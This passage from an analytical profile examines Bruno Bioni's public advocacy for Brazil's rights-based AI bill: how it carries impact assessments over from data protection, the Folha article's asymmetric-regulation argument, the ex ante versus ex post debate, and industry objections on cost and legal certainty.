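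The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee there held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) followed and summarised in a report. By then, Bioni's organisation was lobbying deputies over a text that he had helped to draft. The committee also held a seminar outside Brasília, in Fortaleza, that November (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*).

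As of 26 May 2026, the Chamber had still not voted. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the agenda alongside a separate government bill to create the SIA. The second bill is probably there because, under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that give federal agencies new duties. The newspaper criticized the main text and warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less predictable.

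## The public case for rights-based AI regulation

While the bill has been pending in the Chamber, Bioni has defended it in the press, in policy papers and on an expert panel. His main public statement is a July 2025 article in *Folha de S.Paulo*, one of Brazil's largest newspapers, written with Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, and Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist who had worried in 2022 that Brazil was moving too fast. The article's author notes mention Mendes's role on the commission but not Bioni's, so a reader might take him for an outsider.

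Much of the argument is older than the article and comes from data protection.

### What carries over from data protection

Bioni's 2019 chapter with Maria Luciano had already linked data-protection law to precaution in AI regulation, which means taking protective measures against a serious harm before it is certain to happen. *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) compares the bill with its Brazilian rivals and with rules and proposals from Europe, North America, Chile, China and several international bodies.

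The impact assessment is the tool that carries over most directly. It was used first in environmental law. Before building a road beside a riverbank forest, for example, the builder has to study how the road will affect the forest, and other people get a chance to influence the decision. Data-protection law adopted the idea for risky uses of personal data, and the bill extends it to high-risk AI.

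In the original bill, an algorithmic impact assessment had at least four steps: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring the system afterwards. The company had to record how likely and how serious each harm would be. Bioni and colleagues see the assessment as preventive, so the company has to do it before release. The company then repeats it over the life of the system, because techniques change and accidents reveal risks nobody had thought of.

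The LGPD, Brazil's data-protection law, provides for an impact report but sets no minimum procedure for preparing one, and companies and public bodies have found it hard to put into practice as a result. Bioni and his co-authors therefore wanted the AI law to set out basic steps and criteria, as "a floor and not a ceiling".

They wanted to go further than data-protection law on public scrutiny. Neither the LGPD nor the GDPR makes a company publish its assessment. The original bill would have made the conclusions public, created a public database of high-risk systems, and required government bodies to publish their preliminary assessments whatever the level of risk. They cite the 2019 chapter on "qualified transparency", which helps outsiders hold a company to account. They also apply "co-deliberation", a term from Bioni's book on accountability, to deciding which AI risks are acceptable.

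The bill's provisions for co-deliberation were limited, though. Companies had to describe affected groups' participation in an assessment only if there had been any. The co-authors noted in their comparison that the bill provided for public participation only when a company updated its assessment. They still rated the bill "high" for democratic oversight, which seems generous. In its September 2025 submission to the Chamber, Data Privacy Brasil tried to fill this gap by proposing a right for affected people to take part in assessments of high-risk systems, which civil-society organisations could exercise on their behalf.

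Data law also has limits that a better impact report would not fix. It does not cover systems that use no personal data, and even where the LGPD applies, some of its rights have been weak in practice. Data Privacy Brasil told deputies that X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun training AI on users' data by default. The companies relied on legitimate interests, the legal ground that Bioni had called a chameleon ten years earlier. Users can object under the LGPD, but the organisation considered that right ineffective and the ANPD's response insufficient, so it asked for the AI bill to include a specific right to object to such training. The request is sensible, but the new right could fail in the same way unless companies have to make objecting easy.

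### The *Folha* article

In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) call the claim that regulation kills innovation a fallacy. They argue that the choice is about what kind of country Brazil wants to be, and that a good law can steer innovation towards socially useful ends. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology brings broad prosperity only when rules and rights accompany it.

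They then respond to the criticism that Brazil is copying the EU's AI Act. The European law runs to more than 200 pages and, in their account, relies on central supervisors, such as the new AI Office in Brussels. The Brazilian bill is less prescriptive and leaves most supervision to existing regulators, coordinated through the SIA. They add that the Senate went through four substitute texts, so criticisms of the European law do not automatically apply to the bill.

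This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when Bioni, Garrote and Guedes presented the bill's similarity to foreign rules as a strength. They compared its treatment of risk to the EU's and called the bill the only Brazilian proposal that was "interoperable" with the others they studied. By 2025 critics were targeting the AI Act, so it was more useful to stress the differences. The two positions are compatible, since a law can share a structure with others and still have local details. The bill's definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, discussed in the 2023 note, are better evidence of local content. They come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil.

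The article centres on what its three authors call asymmetric regulation, in which companies' duties and the rights of affected people both grow with the risk of each use. They compare a system that automates irrigation and fertiliser on a farm with one that decides who gets social assistance. The farm system would need neither an algorithmic impact assessment nor explanations of its outputs, while the welfare system would face much heavier requirements.

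If a state used a model to screen a million benefit applications and the model wrongly rejected 1% of them, 10,000 households would go without money they are entitled to. Many of them couldn't afford a lawyer, but the bill would let them challenge the decision without going to court. An impact assessment should also catch some errors before anyone loses money, for instance by checking for out-of-date records like those behind the emergency-aid refusals.

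If the irrigation system makes a mistake, the farmer may lose part of a crop, but can see the problem, switch the system off and complain to the seller. Making the supplier write a long report about fundamental rights would add cost and protect almost nobody. The comparison is a persuasive answer to the exaggerated claim that rights-based regulation would apply the same rules to all software.

It works less well for collective harms. Thousands of automated pumps drawing on the same river could leave a town short of water, even if each farmer is happy with the result. The *Folha* example leaves this problem out. Bioni was aware of the general problem, since the 2023 note had criticised the original bill for not expressly including effects on work and the environment in impact assessments.

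Tying rights to risk also has a drawback. In the text before the Chamber, as Data Privacy Brasil quotes it, everyone affected by an AI system has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but the rights to explanation, challenge and human review apply only to high-risk systems. If a regulator leaves a dangerous use off the high-risk list, the people it harms lose the right to an explanation that might have shown the mistake. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes had called combining risk and rights a "difficult reconciliation", and this is probably the hardest part of it.

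The article's main example of what to avoid is the AI law of Goiás, a state in central Brazil. Some people had promoted the law as an alternative to the federal bill. The three authors say it puts the "rights" of AI developers and operators ahead of those of the public. The law devotes two chapters to attracting data centres and hints at simpler environmental rules, without clearly reserving any computing power for Brazilian companies or universities. It would be enforced by a unit under the state's government secretariat, which they consider open to political interference.

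They compare this to how Texas deregulated to attract Silicon Valley companies, and warn that doing the same nationally would leave Brazil exporting data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to its conditions. They cite faulty facial recognition in Goiás as a sign of what could follow. This warning about national decline is more speculative than the point about enforcement, which is their strongest. A regulator inside the government will find it hard to act against the government's own systems or the investors the government wants to attract.

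The article ends with five proposed improvements to the bill:

- rules for data governance, including "data spaces" where organisations can share data to train AI;
- a stronger role in the SIA for Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to deal with monopolies;
- money for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted material;
- support for open AI systems and for public-interest projects that fit the country's industrial policy;
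- compulsory periodic reviews of the national AI plan.

Most of this is industrial policy, and none of the five would give an individual a new right against an AI system. That may reflect the audience, since deputies worried about growth are more likely to respond to a plan for Brazilian AI than to another list of rights. The data spaces could also conflict with data protection, because they are meant to make more data available for training. Data Privacy Brasil's submission two months later combined data-sharing rules with the proposed right to object.

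### Does Brazil regulate "ex post"?

The *Folha* article distinguishes the bill from the AI Act by saying that Brazil regulates the use of AI in a deferred way, or "ex post". It contrasts this with Europe's "ex ante" model, which it says Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned could make the continent less competitive. Taken literally, the claim about Brazil is wrong, because the Senate's text bans several uses outright, and a ban applies before anyone is hurt. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), that text also sorts systems into risk levels based on an assessment of their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights.

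Bioni's earlier work supports the same conclusion. In 2023 he and his co-authors described the impact assessment as following an "ex ante" logic, with a later component when the company updates it. The original bill also required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before it went on the market. They compared the Brazilian and EU proposals and found that both regulated risk before and after release. Both texts have since changed, but the *Folha* article still anticipates demanding requirements for a system that controls access to welfare.

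A narrower version of the claim is correct. Under the text before the Chamber, sector regulators would draw up detailed lists of high-risk uses after the law passes, with public participation and an analysis of the rules' effects. Part of the rule-making is therefore deferred, and regulators can adapt it as the technology changes. A company would still have work to do before releasing a high-risk system.

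### The risks Bioni stresses

Bioni's main concerns are discrimination, unequal access to services, Brazil's dependence on foreign technology, and the gap between what companies know about their systems and what the public can find out. In his answer to MIT Sloan Management Review warning of technocracy, he cited UNESCO's work on mapping AI incidents, President Biden's executive order with its mandatory impact assessments, and the Brazilian bill's public database as steps towards closing that gap.

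In 2026 the panel asked whether responsible AI programmes should cover effects on the workforce. Nearly 80% of members agreed or strongly agreed, and Bioni strongly agreed, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* (2026). He thought the debate focused too much on lost jobs. On digital labour platforms, for example, algorithms already set prices, assign shifts, rank workers and enforce performance targets.

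He proposed collective bargaining as the remedy. Unions could negotiate for consultation before an employer introduces AI, information about automated decisions, and limits on surveillance. This fits his earlier doubts about consent at work, since employees who can't freely refuse an employer's request may do better with a union negotiating on their behalf. Collective bargaining would help less where platform workers have no union or no recognised employer to bargain with.

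The *Folha* article mentions catastrophic risk in one passage. Bioni and his co-authors recall that in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology leaders warned the US Congress about "existential risks" and asked for strict regulation. They contrast this with the industry's very different message in 2025, a change they attribute partly to its new closeness to the Trump administration. They do not say whether they think the danger is real.

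General-purpose models are a problem for his approach even if they cause no catastrophe. A system that can draft a recipe, screen a job applicant or write malware has no single context of use, so it is hard to place in a risk category. Bioni and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this strained the risk-based model. They suggested requiring developers to consider risks they could reasonably expect as well as known ones, and dividing duties more clearly along the chain from developer to user. These measures help with foreseeable misuse, but they depend on developers being able to predict what their models will do.

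### Cost and legal certainty

Industry critics say the bill would hold Brazil back. Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the board of the Brazilian Association of Software Companies, wrote in a personal capacity that Brazil was trying to build "the most restrictive framework on the planet" while other countries made room for innovation. The 2023 comparison gives some reason to doubt his claim. Chile's bill, for instance, would have required a regulator's approval before anyone could use certain AI systems, while the Brazilian bill let suppliers make the first assessment.

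ACT (2026), an app-industry group, makes a more careful objection. It argues that Brazil's competition and consumer laws probably already offer a way to handle the issues, and that policymakers should learn from real uses of AI before setting permanent rules. Those laws would help a customer misled by a company, but they seem a poor fit for the family refused a benefit, since the state isn't selling the family anything. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes had also argued that rules for individual sectors are not enough, because the same harms occur in many sectors, and that a general law gives sector rules a common foundation.

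Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* responds to the wider claim that regulation hinders innovation. It points out that the consumer code and the LGPD did not damage the market economy, and that health care, aviation and finance are heavily regulated and still innovative. It also reports that ChatGPT, when asked to play a lobbyist against AI laws, gave the familiar arguments about innovation and self-regulation. This shows that the arguments are common, but they could still be correct.

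Both the organisation and the *Folha* authors cite Pix, Brazil's popular instant-payment system, which the central bank developed with financial institutions. Pix is good evidence that a regulator can help create something new. It is weaker evidence that a small company can afford an impact assessment, because the central bank was building a service it wanted people to use. The *Folha* authors also expect the bill's flexible approach to lower transaction costs over time, but they give no estimate.

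The objection Jornal Empresas & Negócios raised about predictability is stronger, because the flexibility Bioni favours could make the rules harder to predict. If the law leaves the details to sector regulators, companies have to wait for each one to act and may get different answers.

Data Privacy Brasil made much the same point in its September 2025 submission. The text before the Chamber no longer set out a method for impact assessments, so sector regulators would have to supply one. The organisation warned that this would delay enforcement and treat companies unequally, depending on how quickly their regulator moved. A company acting in good faith could be penalised for choosing an inadequate method. The organisation therefore asked deputies to write the method into the law, using the same four steps that Bioni and his co-authors had found in the original bill, and to remove sector regulators'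 power to define the procedure. Companies would then know what to prepare for, but the rules would lose some of the flexibility that Bioni had praised in *Folha* two months earlier.
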